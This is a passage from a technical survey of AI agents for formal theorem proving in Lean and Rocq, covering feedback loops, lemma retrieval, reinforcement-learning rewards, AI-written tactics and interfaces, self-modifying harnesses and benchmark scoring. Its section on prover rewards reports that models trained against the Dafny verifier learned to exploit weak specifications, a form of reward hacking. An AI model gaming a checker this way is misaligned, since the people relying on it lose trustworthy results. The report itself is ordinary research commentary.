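They then built an agent around Claude Opus 4.5, adding one part at a time. The biggest improvement came from feedback: after a failed attempt, the model tried again with its own code and Lean's error messages, including the open goal at each remaining `sorry`. The second-biggest came from memory, because a model that sees only its latest attempt tends to repeat older mistakes. The best form of memory was a short notebook that the model rewrote after every round. With it, the agent proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost than with a transcript of the last five attempts. Tools for searching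 Mathlib and the web helped less than feedback or memory.

With a larger reasoning budget and up to 50 rounds, the agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in a single run, using about 4.2 million tokens per problem. Hilbert, a much more elaborate system, scored 55.9% with 1,880 million tokens per problem, though elsewhere the same paper gives its score as 45.9%. So a simple loop provided most of the benefit of a complicated prover, at least with a model as strong as Opus 4.5.

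### Finding lemmas and splitting the problem

No model reliably reproduces the names and exact statements of all of Mathlib's theorems, and Requena and colleagues found that wrong or misused library theorems and tactics were the largest source of errors. Lemma retrieval addresses this by searching the library for relevant theorems. A typical search engine turns each theorem and the query into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and returns the theorems whose lists are closest to the query's. Early systems such as LeanDojo's ReProver retrieved lemmas automatically to help predict each tactic. Current agents decide when to search. In Yao's experiments, GPT-5.4 made about five searches for every proof it submitted.

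Splitting a theorem into subgoals makes each piece short enough to prove separately. Draft-Sketch-Prove, originally a method for Isabelle, set the pattern. A model drafts a proof in ordinary language, turns it into a formal outline with gaps, and leaves the gaps to automatic tools. In Lean an outline might look like this:

```lean
theorem at_least_two (x : ℝ) : 2 ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 3 := by
  have nonneg : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
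  have form : x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 3 = (x - 1) ^ 2 + 2 := by sorry
  rw [form]
  linarith
```

Lean accepts the outline, so the theorem follows from the two claims. The tactic `positivity` fills the first gap and `ring` fills the second. When a gap is too hard, a recursive system such as Hilbert splits it further.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) tested decomposition on verified programs in Lean. With the same base model, decomposition combined with a step that revises failed proofs raised the pass rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. On a larger benchmark, it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. However, a system using this method may spend its whole budget on a false subgoal, which can never be proved.

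### The prover's verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several proofs of each statement, the prover checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to label data, but one verdict on a long proof gives little information about which steps were good.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, compared rewards for finished proofs with rewards for single tactics. Their starting point is a standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm converts the reward into an "advantage":

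```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If one proof in a group of four passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful proof has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed proof has −0.58. Every token in a proof receives the same advantage, so training penalizes the correct opening steps of a failed proof as much as the mistake that made it fail.

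Kim and Yun add a second signal from Lean's error log. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. In a successful proof every tactic gets 1. The algorithm subtracts the group mean and adds the result to the first token of each tactic, which is normally the tactic's name. For a failed proof of five tactics with an error in the third, the numbers are:

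| Tactic | 1 | 2 | 3 (error) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic reward | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| After subtracting the mean | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| With the proof's own advantage | −0.88 | −0.88 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.93 |

The distinction is small, and the model still becomes less likely to repeat sound steps from a failed proof. The tactic rewards matter most when all four proofs fail. The first formula then provides no guidance, but the tactic rewards still distinguish the steps before an error from those after it.

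A tactic can run without an error and still be a bad move. For example, the tactic `left` replaces the goal "a or b" with the goal "a", and Lean allows this even if only b is provable. Lean therefore checks whether each step is valid, but not whether it makes progress toward a proof.

The experiment used STP-Lean, a specialized model with 7 billion parameters, and 10,000 training samples. With 64 attempts per problem, rewarding both finished proofs and individual tactics raised the share of miniF2F problems solved from 56.7% to 59.2%. Rewarding only finished proofs gave about half that gain, and rewarding only tactics gave almost none. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the score at 64 attempts did not improve. In one control, every tactic in a failed proof received the same penalty. This worked slightly better than fine-grained rewards on miniF2F with 32 attempts and slightly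 worse in the other three comparisons, which weakens the case for fine-grained rewards. The combination probably helps a little, but the experiment doesn't establish which part is responsible.

When Tan used the Dafny verifier as the reward, training raised the rate of verified programs from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and gave the models the verifier's feedback over several turns. On the remaining tasks, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is a more believable gain.

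### Coding agents with prover tools

Formalizing a theory takes much more than proving given theorems. In 2025 an engineer at the verification company Galois used Claude Code to formalize a paper the engineer had co-written years earlier on reasoning about concurrent programs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists the other work: choosing concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking up theorems and finding out why Lean rejects something. The specialized models the engineer tried were no real help because they only proved individual theorems. Claude Code could do all of these jobs by editing files, running the build and reading the errors.

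The agent wrote about 2,500 lines and completed half of the plan, and it became noticeably better once it had tools for querying the proof state. The engineer still thought the work had taken longer than doing it by hand. Conceptual mistakes that produced no error message did the most damage, because the agent recorded its misunderstanding in comments and later relied on them.

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into a full proving system. It connects Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, to tools that show the goals at any position in a file, try several tactics at once and search Mathlib. Another tool writes proofs in ordinary language. One copy of Gemini 3 Pro proposes a solution and another criticizes it, for up to 20 rounds. The tool accepts a solution only if it passes three separate checks.

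The agent solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam without internet access or parallel runs. AxiomProver, a closed system, also solved 12, while ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 and Harmonic's Aristotle 10. The agent's usual budget was about $50 per problem, but it needed roughly $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, which took 34 hours.

The agent solved 11 of the 12 problems with the tool for informal proofs, but only 4 without it. The last problem, A5, was solved after the researchers gave its key lemma to a subagent with a fresh context and hints from GPT-5.2. The perfect score thus came from combining three companies' models, and much of the improvement came from better mathematics before any Lean code was written. Twelve problems are a small sample, and the researchers adapted the budget and the method to the hardest one.

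Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, addressed the inefficiency of such agents. An agent that edits text has to run the checker, look up the line number of an error, read the code around it and ask for the proof state. Each call resends the whole conversation to the model, and every edit shifts the lines below it.

The agent AoA works in Isabelle and edits a proof tree that shows each proof step with the goals it leaves. In one example, the agent has to prove that inserting x into a search tree adds x and changes nothing else. It fills slot 1 with an instruction to use induction on the search tree. The reply shows two new goals, one for an empty search tree and one for a search tree with two branches, each with a numbered slot for its proof. The agent can leave the first goal to automatic solvers and split the second into cases. If it later replaces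 the induction step with another that produces the same number of goals, the proofs underneath stay in place.

Xu and colleagues compared AoA with Amazon's Isabelle agent on 31 proof obligations from programs verified in Why3. Both agents used Opus 4.8 and had up to three hours per problem. Amazon's agent had solved 15 problems when the researchers stopped its run, by which time it had cost more than $1,500. AoA solved 29. On the problems that both solved, AoA cost less than half as much, adjusted for differences in caching.

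Besides editing a tree, AoA differs from Amazon's agent in using Minilang, a new proof language that leaves routine reasoning to solvers. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a third agent that writes Minilang as ordinary text, and it solved 25 of the same 31 problems. Minilang, together with other differences between the agents, therefore accounts for most of the additional proofs, and editing a tree accounts for four. Editing a tree had a larger effect on token use, since the text version used almost four times as many tokens on these problems. With the newer model GPT 6 sol, AoA solved all of miniF2F at an average cost of 17 cents per problem.

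### A plain loop against tree search

If a strong agent can recover from its own errors, it may not need a search program to direct it. Yao tested this on 423 tasks from Bursuc and colleagues' vericoding benchmark, where a model must write a program in Lean and prove that it meets a given specification.

Yao first repeated the benchmark's original procedure, in which a model gets five attempts and sees its last failed code and the errors, but has no search tool and can't reason at length. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. Yao then allowed reasoning, kept everything in one conversation and added a search tool for Mathlib. With these changes and 10 calls to the model, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3%. Because Yao made the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

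Yao then built several designs in which a parent model directs subagents. In the first, the subagents try different strategies, and the parent chooses a partial proof from which the next group continues. In the later designs the parent chooses among whole conversations. GPT-5.4 solved the following shares of the tasks:

| Design | 10 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent loop | 60.3% | 79.7% | 95.0% |
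| Search over partial proofs | 43.7% | 51.5% | 67.8% |
| Search over conversations, new subagents start fresh | 55.8% | 67.8% | 81.8% |
| Search over conversations, new subagents inherit one | 56.5% | 74.5% | 88.2% |

The first search design did badly because its subagents received a partial proof but not a record of how earlier subagents had reached it. They used their turns to look up lemmas again, making more than 11 searches per submission. Results improved as the designs preserved more of the conversation. A record of failed attempts and useful lemmas apparently helped the model more than a half-finished proof did.

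The number of calls also greatly affected the results. On the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the plain loop had solved 20 after 20 calls and 42 after 30. The best search design was ahead by two tasks at 20 calls but behind by nine at 50, so an experiment with fewer calls could easily have favored it.

These results are evidence against tree search in which a parent model chooses branches by judgment, as Yao's did, without a trained scoring function. They don't show that tree search in general is obsolete. Aristotle, which combines search with trained models that evaluate proof states, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

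### Why general agents overtook many specialized provers

A few years ago, general models wrote Lean so poorly that specialized training was often necessary. They now outperform specialized models in many settings, most clearly on unfamiliar mathematics. In *LAMP*, Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) wrote a small Lean library for combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of symbols, which Mathlib does not cover. They tested several systems on 90 theorems from the library and gave each system the same background on the field.

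Three specialized provers each solved between 1 and 8 of the 90 theorems. Kimi K2.6, a general model, solved 53 without agents. The same model solved 87 with LAMP, in which one agent plans the proof, another writes it, and both receive Lean's errors. One of the three unsolved statements was false, and the planner correctly refused to prove it.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The specialized models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and LAMP could make nine attempts per theorem. The setup may also have lowered the largest specialized model's score. In a check on 10 ordinary miniF2F problems, that model solved only 2, while a smaller model from the same family solved 6. But even without an agent, the general model leads by too much for these details to explain. Provers trained on a fixed version of Mathlib learn its vocabulary and have trouble using definitions that appear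 only in the prompt.

LAMP's score fell to 84.4% without tools and to 85.6% with a single agent in place of a planner and a builder. The drop was largest on the 17 hardest theorems, of which the full system solved 15, compared with 8 without tools and 10 with a single agent. Changing the model could matter more, as the full system solved 68.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Similarly, Yao found that GPT-5.4-mini solved fewer tasks with 50 calls than GPT-5.4 did with 10. Requena and colleagues found that the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models inside the same agent. Bad imports, often from outdated versions of Lean and Mathlib, explain part of this difference. They caused 56% of the errors of Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those of Gemini 3 Pro, against about 1% or less for the Claude models.

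These experiments suggest that the model mostly determines the limit on performance, and that feedback and memory help it get close to that limit. Search tools and dividing the work into roles also help somewhat, especially on hard problems. However, the effects of the model and the agent are becoming harder to measure separately, because companies now train models to use their own agents. *AutoformBench* (2026) compares Opus 5 in a neutral agent loop with Opus 5 in Claude Code on the same 341 tasks, but it cannot separate the effects of Claude Code's instructions, its way of condensing long conversations, and the model's training on Claude Code's tools.

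The published experiments also leave out some of the strongest systems. According to Xu and colleagues, Aleph Prover has solved 99.4% of PutnamBench at an average of $68 per problem, but its developers have not described its design in detail. Specialized training still helps when the trained model can work with Lean instead of writing each proof in one go. Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to use Lean and search tools during reinforcement learning, solved 87.9% of PutnamBench, far more than the simple agent of Requena and colleagues.

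*AIProver* (2026) combines the two approaches to formalize research mathematics. It starts with an open model and a harness that improves itself between rounds. With the harness alone, 84.4% of the model's output type-checked, but only 22.6% reached a full proof. Training the model inside the harness raised the full-proof rate to 36.7%. General coding agents then did the planning and called the trained model for the Lean work, which raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 34.1% to 62.4%. With Claude Code as the planner, the combination solved more than Numina-Lean-Agent and cost 24% less, partly because the trained model runs on local hardware and the larger model uses fewer tokens.

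## Experiments on AI that writes tactics, decision procedures and tools

When a model finishes a proof with `linarith`, it uses a tactic that somebody else wrote. The model needs only a rough idea of what the tactic can do, because Lean shows immediately whether the call worked. Writing a tactic like `linarith` is much harder. The tactic has to work on goals nobody has seen and finish in reasonable time, and success on one goal is only weak evidence that it will work on another.

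AI systems now do parts of the work of writing tactics, decision procedures and tools. A few extract or learn tactics from existing proofs, but most experiments concern the software that connects an agent to a prover.

### Certificates: search outside the kernel

*How to design tools for formalization* (Lewis, 2026) explains `linarith`, Lean's tactic for linear inequalities, as a search followed by a proof. The tactic has to find a combination of hypotheses that leads to a contradiction, and there can be a huge number of combinations. The tactic's author can leave this search to an ordinary program, of any design and with any number of bugs, as long as the program returns a certificate, which is a small piece of data that routine steps can turn into a proof.

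Suppose that x and y are real numbers, that 2x + y is at least 7, and that x and y are each at most 2. No such numbers exist. The certificate for this is the list of multipliers 1, 2, 1:

```
1 × (7 ≤ 2x + y)   gives   7 ≤ 2x + y
2 × (x ≤ 2)        gives   2x ≤ 4
1 × (y ≤ 2)        gives   y ≤ 2
add all three:             7 + 2x + y ≤ 2x + y + 6
cancel 2x + y:             7 ≤ 6
```

Lewis gives the general rule. Moving every term to the left puts each hypothesis in the form "expression ≤ 0", "expression < 0" or "expression = 0". If one can find nonnegative multipliers that make the weighted sum of the expressions exactly zero, with a positive multiplier on at least one strict inequality, the hypotheses imply 0 < 0. In the example, the expressions are 7 − 2x − y, x − 2 and y − 2, and their weighted sum is 1. Adding the known fact −1 < 0 brings the sum to zero and supplies the strict inequality.

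The multipliers lead to a proof like this one:

```lean
theorem no_solution (x y : ℝ) (h1 : 7 ≤ 2 * x + y)
    (h2 : x ≤ 2) (h3 : y ≤ 2) : False := by
  have twice : 2 * x ≤ 2 * 2 :=
    mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left h2 (by norm_num)
  have total : (7 : ℝ) ≤ 2 * 2 + 2 :=
    h1.trans (add_le_add twice h3)
  norm_num at total
```

An AI that wanted to write such a tactic would have to write three pieces of code:

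| Piece | Result in the example | Effect of a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, which extracts the coefficients of x, y and 1 from the hypotheses | (−2, −1, 7), (1, 0, −2), (0, 1, −2) | The search works on the wrong problem, and the proof usually fails |
| Search | 1, 2, 1 | The proof fails, or the tactic gives up on a goal it should prove |
| Proof builder | A term like the one above | The kernel rejects the term |

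The kernel checks only the finished term, not how the search found the number 2. It checks that 2 is not negative, that the lemmas about multiplying and adding inequalities apply to these hypotheses, and that 7 ≤ 6 is false.

With the wrong multipliers 1, 1, 1, the sum simplifies to 3 ≤ x. This follows from the hypotheses, but x has not canceled, so the builder cannot derive a contradiction. A negative multiplier also fails, because the builder would need a proof that the multiplier is at least 0. The multipliers 2, 4, 2 work as well as the original ones and yield 14 ≤ 12. So, as Lewis points out, it doesn't matter where the multipliers come from. Mathlib has two programs that search for them, a computer algebra system could supply them, and a language model could guess them.

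The kernel does not protect against a search that misses a certificate. The tactic then fails on a provable goal, and the user may wrongly conclude that the goal is false or needs another method. Expert-written tactics have such gaps too. The Lean community's *Automation* describes `omega`, the standard tactic for linear arithmetic on integers, as "not yet a full decision procedure".

### Reflection: proving the algorithm once

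The author can instead write the algorithm as a function inside the logic, prove it correct once, and let the kernel run it. Logicians call this proof by reflection. A Lean function cannot inspect how somebody wrote its argument, so the method needs a data type that represents formulas. For equations in algebra, Lewis lists four components:

```
RingSyntax          data that represents an expression
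interp              turns the data back into the expression's value
normalize           rewrites the data into a standard form
normalize_correct   theorem: if two standard forms agree,
                    the two values are equal
```

To prove x(y + z) = zx + yx for real numbers, a short metaprogram first writes both sides as data. The kernel runs `normalize` on each side, obtains xy + xz both times, and `normalize_correct` yields the equation. Nobody has to trust the metaprogram, because the kernel also checks that `interp` turns the data back into the original goal. (The equation on Lewis's own slide, x(y + z) = zx + 2yz − zy, is false: if x and y are 1 and z is 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The tactic would find two different standard forms and fail.)

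Reflection produces very small proof terms, but the kernel has to do the computation, and kernels are slow at running programs. A reflective `linarith` would make the kernel carry out the whole search for multipliers. Some tactics therefore combine the two methods. Lean's `bv_decide`, which proves facts about machine integers, sends the problem to an outside solver, then checks the solver's certificate with a program proved correct in Lean. This checker runs as compiled code, so users must trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

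For an AI, writing a tactic that uses certificates is mostly a programming task, and mistakes in the tactic show up one goal at a time. With reflection, the AI has to prove a general theorem about its algorithm. This prevents a wrong algorithm from being used, but it turns the task into software verification.

### Why tactics rarely have correctness proofs

Most Lean tactics have no correctness theorem. Lewis considers what it would take to prove one for `interval_cases`, which splits a goal into one case for each possible value of a bounded variable. The tactic's author would need a formal account of what expressions, proof states and environments mean, and then theorems about the many internal functions the tactic calls.

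Lewis also doubts that anybody knows what the specification should be. A tactic that always fails never proves anything false, so soundness alone is a useless standard. Users want a tactic to succeed on the goals they have, which is hard to state as a theorem. Checking each output takes less work than verifying the tactic and provides all the soundness anyone needs.

*Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a metaprogram whose command `differentiate` takes a function such as log(3/x) and returns a derivative, a condition under which the derivative is valid, and a proof that the kernel checks. The program finds a theorem in Mathlib that matches the outermost operation, here the logarithm, and applies it. This leaves the simpler derivative of 3/x to find, and a side condition that 3/x is not 0. The program repeats the procedure on the simpler derivative and collects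 the side conditions. The resulting derivative equals −1/x for all x other than 0.

The command differentiated all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. An early design tried every derivative theorem on every goal, and failed attempts were slow because Lean unfolded deep definitions before stopping. Sorting the theorems by the function they differentiate made the command 8.6 times faster. The kernel would have accepted the proofs at either speed, so an AI that writes tactics has to measure running time to find such problems.

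### Tactics from existing proofs

People often write a tactic after noticing that they keep repeating the same steps. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents TacMiner, which automates this for Rocq using a search algorithm rather than a language model.

Comparing the text of proofs works poorly, because two proofs can take the same steps in a different order and with different names. TacMiner turns each proof into a graph. Each use of a tactic is a node, and an arrow leads from one use to another if the later one works on a goal or hypothesis that the earlier one produced. In one proof from the verified C compiler CompCert, two unrelated tactics stand between `red in H`, which simplifies a hypothesis, and `rewrite H`, which uses it. In the graph an arrow connects them directly. The same pair occurs in another proof,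 so TacMiner makes a new tactic:

```
Ltac simplRewrite H := red in H; rewrite H.
```

TacMiner repeatedly chooses the pattern that shortens the whole collection of proofs most and rewrites the proofs with it. This took about 13 minutes in total for 14 topics from a textbook, CompCert, a number library and several program logics.

According to the paper's table, the topics contain 819 proofs, but its text gives 918, which is also the number of tactics that TacMiner learned. The average learned tactic combines 3.6 steps and can be used in only 2.6 places. A person would probably not want to memorize more tactics than there are proofs, but a model can be given the relevant ones in its prompt.

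When TacMiner learned from 65% of the proofs, its tactics made the remaining proofs 26% shorter, counted in tactic calls. An older method that compares sequences of steps managed 9%. Xin and colleagues then gave the tactics to Copra, a proof agent, running on GPT-4o:

| Tactics available to Copra | Theorems proved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Built-in only | 11 |
| With tactics from the older method | 18 |
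| With tactics from TacMiner | 30 |

This very large apparent gain was measured on theorems the researchers had chosen because Copra made partial progress on them and their known proofs could use at least one TacMiner tactic. The result shows that a model can use unfamiliar tactics when they fit, but not how often they fit. GPT-4o is also a weak prover by current standards.

TacMiner's tactics are also fixed sequences of steps. Its graphs record the steps of a proof but not why the author chose them, so the tool cannot learn a tactic that inspects the goal and chooses its steps accordingly, as a decision procedure must.

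### A learned tactic with very small steps

*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the steps smaller. An ordinary Lean tactic can take an argument of any length, so a program that searches for proofs has infinitely many options at each step. For example, `use` proves that something exists when given an example, which might be an enormous formula. Nazrin uses a fixed set of "atomic" tactics that offer only finitely many choices in any proof state. Together they can in principle build a proof of any provable Lean statement, because they cover every kind of expression that can occur in a proof term.

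To prove that there is a number that is at least 2, for instance, Nazrin can leave the number unspecified and apply the fact that every number is at least as large as itself. Lean then fills in 2.

Aniva and colleagues wrote an algorithm that converts finished proof terms into atomic steps, because human proofs aren't written that way. It succeeded on about 58% of 170,180 theorems from Lean's standard library and Mathlib. They trained a small neural network, with between 1.5 and 11 million parameters, on the results. The network can suggest thousands of tactics per minute on an ordinary computer without a graphics card.

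The researchers trained Nazrin on one part of a library and tested it on the next, as if a user were extending the library. Within 15 seconds per theorem, it proved 57% of a sample from the standard library and 34% of a sample from Mathlib, including some theorems that Aesop and `grind` could not prove.

These figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The samples come from theorems that the algorithm could convert, and Nazrin received exactly the lemmas it needed for each one. Aesop also received these lemmas, but `grind` did not. Nazrin is a good example of untrusted search inside a tactic. The network wrote no code, but it replaces rules that a programmer would otherwise write by hand, and the kernel checks its proofs like any others.

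### An interface that Claude wrote

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) describes the most convincing experiment on tools, in which Claude Fable 5 built an interface between an agent and the Rocq prover. Claude started with a server that could only compile a whole file. It then proposed one feature at a time, wrote the code, and tested it by having a smaller model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt a fixed set of problems with and without the feature.

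Most tests used 60 problems, divided into three groups by difficulty, with two attempts at each problem. A feature was normally kept if it gained at least two successes in one group and lost no more than two in any other. The researchers set the goals and rules and reviewed the work daily, but did not help design the features.

Claude kept commands for trying a tactic, undoing it and reading the proof state in a live session, which cut a typical call from 266 milliseconds to about 1 millisecond. It also kept `auto_close`, which tries a series of existing automatic tactics on a goal. It did not keep a command for searching the library, a standard part of such interfaces. The agents used that command heavily but solved no more problems with it. A team of three cooperating agents did worse than a single agent.

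The largest gain came from loading some of Rocq's arithmetic tactics in advance. These tactics need an extra import, which the rules against cheating did not allow. Out of 488 attempts, the change turned 99 failures into successes and 5 successes into failures.

Claude's code also had a bug that sometimes made `auto_close` report a goal as closed when a tactic had done nothing. The bug could not inflate the scores, because the researchers' test program recompiled every finished proof separately.

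The final test used 244 competition problems that had played no part in the design. The comparison included Rocq-MCP, an established interface. The costs are averages over problems that the model solved with all three interfaces:

| Model | Compiler only | Rocq-MCP | Claude's interface | Cost per proof, Rocq-MCP | Cost per proof, Claude's interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 33% | 48% | $0.05 | $0.04 |
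| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 72% | 80% | $0.16 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 72% | 76% | $0.19 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 80% | 88% | $0.03 | $0.02 |

With stronger Claude models, the advantage over Rocq-MCP shrinks from 15 points to 4, but the cost saving grows from about a fifth to more than a third. `auto_close` solves 21% of the problems without any model, so existing tactics provide part of the benefit.

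Viennot and colleagues also tested five small projects in which an agent had to write definitions as well as proofs. Sonnet completed 14 of 20 runs with Claude's interface, 12 with Rocq-MCP and 10 with the compiler alone. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. Claude had used the same projects to try to improve the interface, but none of its three proposals helped enough to keep.

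The tools transferred only partly to Lean. On 60 Putnam problems, Sonnet solved 33% with a Lean version of Claude's interface, the same as with the compiler alone, and 42% with lean-lsp-mcp, a popular interface for Lean. Claude's version was the cheapest and fastest on the problems Sonnet solved with all three setups. Sonnet may have seen lean-lsp-mcp or published Putnam solutions in training, which would make the comparison unfair, but the result still suggests that an interface tuned for one prover may not raise success in another.

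### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A harness connects a model to the prover and determines what information the model retains, when it retries and how it divides a problem. In *AIProver*, a coding agent rewrites the whole harness while the proving model stays the same. The agent has access to every earlier version, including rejected ones, with scores and Lean's error messages for each problem. The search usually continues from a high-scoring version, but it also favors versions that it has rarely modified. It accepts a new version only if it scores higher than the best so far.

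The score gives partial credit. A file that doesn't type-check gets 0.05, a complete proof of the wrong theorem 0.30, an unfinished proof of the right theorem 0.50, and a complete proof of the right theorem at least 0.90. Without the higher scores for the right theorem, the search could favor harnesses that prove an easier one.

With the original harness, the output compiled for 57.6% of the problems and contained a complete proof of the right theorem for 15.7%. Rewriting the harness raised the compilation rate by about 27 percentage points but the proof rate by only 7, so the rewrite mostly prevented technical errors.

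Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, let one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, both write proofs and rewrite the code that organizes its work. The first agent attempted each theorem once and could not repair its attempt. Each of 15 generations added at most three modified agents. A separate program, which the agents could not change, checked whether Lean accepted each proof.

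The practice problems also became harder over time. When every agent in a generation had solved a problem, the system could replace it with a new one. To keep scores comparable, it tested the best agent on both the old and new sets. For example, if that agent solved 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, the system would multiply later scores by 1.25. By the end, the combined factor had reached 3.17.

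On miniF2F, the first agent solved 12.7% of the problems. The best later agent solved 45.1% in a run with changing practice problems and 32.0% in a run with fixed ones. This is weak evidence for changing the problems, since Li and colleagues ran each version only once. They also tested nine agents from the changing run and only two from the fixed one, which gave the changing run more chances at a high score. A ninth-generation agent from the changing run did worse than the first agent.

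The agents mostly rediscovered a simple loop that already works well for other agents. The best ones wrote a whole proof, read Lean's errors and tried again. Most of the tools they wrote check whether a lemma exists before the model uses it. Some agents wrote code to split theorems into lemmas, but they often failed to combine the proved lemmas into a full proof. The successful agents also kept `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts compiled code, as a shortcut. *AIProver* counts proofs that use it as failures, so the two systems' scores don't measure quite the same thing.

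Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026), in *RocqSmith*, compared several automatic ways to improve a Rocq agent. The test set had 150 theorems from a project on computer memory models. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1 with at most 20 tool calls per theorem:

| Method | Time to optimize | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | 19% |
| Up to four successful runs added to the prompt | 45 minutes | 40% |
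| MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and examples | 12 hours | 43% |
| SIMBA, a random search over prompts | 14 hours | 43% |
| GEPA, an evolutionary search over prompts | 32 hours | 17% |
| ADAS, in which a model writes the agent's control flow | 70 hours | 17% |
| Agent designed by people | not reported | 53% |

Adding examples took under an hour and provided nearly all the improvement. The code that ADAS wrote contained rigid rules that suited the training theorems, and later attempts didn't improve on an early one. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and Claude Fable 5 did far better at a related task. But Claude also had a better experiment, because Claude tested one change at a time and could see what each contributed.

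### Tactic languages for AI

People designed today's tactics for human readers. Lewis notes that many Mathlib tactics change the proof term only slightly and exist mainly because their notation is convenient. He advises making each tactic do one thing perfectly and behave predictably, since a tactic that sometimes succeeds outside its intended scope confuses users. An AI may have different needs, as it can read long documentation quickly and has no trouble with repetitive syntax, but every extra call uses more time and compute.

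Lewis leads a project on this at Brown University. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *An AI-Focused Tactic for Language Learning*, the team will compare the structure of proofs written by AI and by people, identify which forms AI agents tend to use, and design Lean tactics to match. The team also plans to build a model that formalizes mathematics. It has not yet announced any results.

The nearest available evidence is Minilang, the Isabelle proof language that probably explains much of AoA's lead over Amazon's agent. Nazrin's atomic tactics are another language for machines, but they were made for a small network that cannot write text.

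### AI-written tactics in use

It is hard to find a tactic or decision procedure that an AI mainly wrote and that other people now rely on. AI has probably written parts of some, given how much Lean code it now produces, but there are very few published accounts with measurements. De Moura has AI write short metaprograms to isolate faults. These show that AI can do this kind of programming, but each is written for a single occasion.

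The evidence for interfaces is better. According to Viennot and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 designed Rocq-MCP after analyzing records of an earlier experiment. Other researchers have since used it, including for proofs about a verified garbage collector, and their newer interface improves on it.

None of these experiments directly tests the harder skill. A good test would have a strong model write a new decision procedure, then measure how other agents perform on unseen goals with and without it, on the same budget. It would also have to count the goals on which the procedure runs too long, because a slow tactic can use up an agent's whole budget.

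### Success, cost and proof length

New tools raise success most when the agent is weak or poorly equipped. All four models had success rates at least 30 points higher with Claude's interface than with the bare compiler. Switching to it from Rocq-MCP, which already offered a live session, raised Haiku's rate by 15 points and Opus's by only 4. Li and colleagues began with an agent that could not retry. There is little evidence yet that AI-written tools let a strong, well-equipped model prove theorems it could not prove before.

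The savings in cost and time are more convincing. All four models showed them in Rocq, and there were smaller savings in Lean even though the success rate there did not improve. A call that replaces many steps is useful even to a model that could have written all the steps itself.

Shorter proofs matter less than they used to. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that language models have become the automation proof authors always wanted. People needed tidy proofs partly because they had to repair them whenever the program changed. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. That reason for tidiness matters much less if an agent can redo a broken proof with little effort. Langley makes an exception for proofs so complicated that checking them takes vast amounts of memory.

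In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel* (2026), researchers verifying xv6, a small operating system kernel, repeatedly asked an agent to find slow proofs and speed them up. One of its methods was to write highly specialized proofs that use no automation. A person would rarely have the patience to write and maintain these, but they are faster to check, so agents can try more ideas in the same time. The researchers also built a tool that saves Rocq's state and rechecks a file only from the first changed line, much like the live session in Claude's interface.

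## Benchmarks for proofs and verified programs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for counting successes. A formal proof counts as a success if Lean accepts it, but a system's score also depends on how many attempts it gets, whether the formal statements are correct, and how much of the work the benchmark supplies at the start. The best systems now solve nearly everything in several well-known benchmarks, so these conditions can explain more of the difference between two scores than the systems themselves do.

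### Pass@k and the budget behind a score

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one theorem, researchers sample n proofs, count the c proofs that Lean accepts, and work out how likely it is that k proofs drawn at random from the n include a correct one:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen proofs are wrong. If 5 of a model's 100 proofs of a theorem are correct, pass@1 is 5%. For k = 10 the fraction is about 0.58, so pass@10 is about 42%. Pass@50 for the same set of proofs is 97%.

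A benchmark score averages pass@k over all problems, and pass@1 does not determine pass@10. A model with a pass@1 of 5% has a pass@10 of 42% if 5 of its 100 proofs are correct for every problem, but only 5% if it always proves one problem in twenty and never proves the others.

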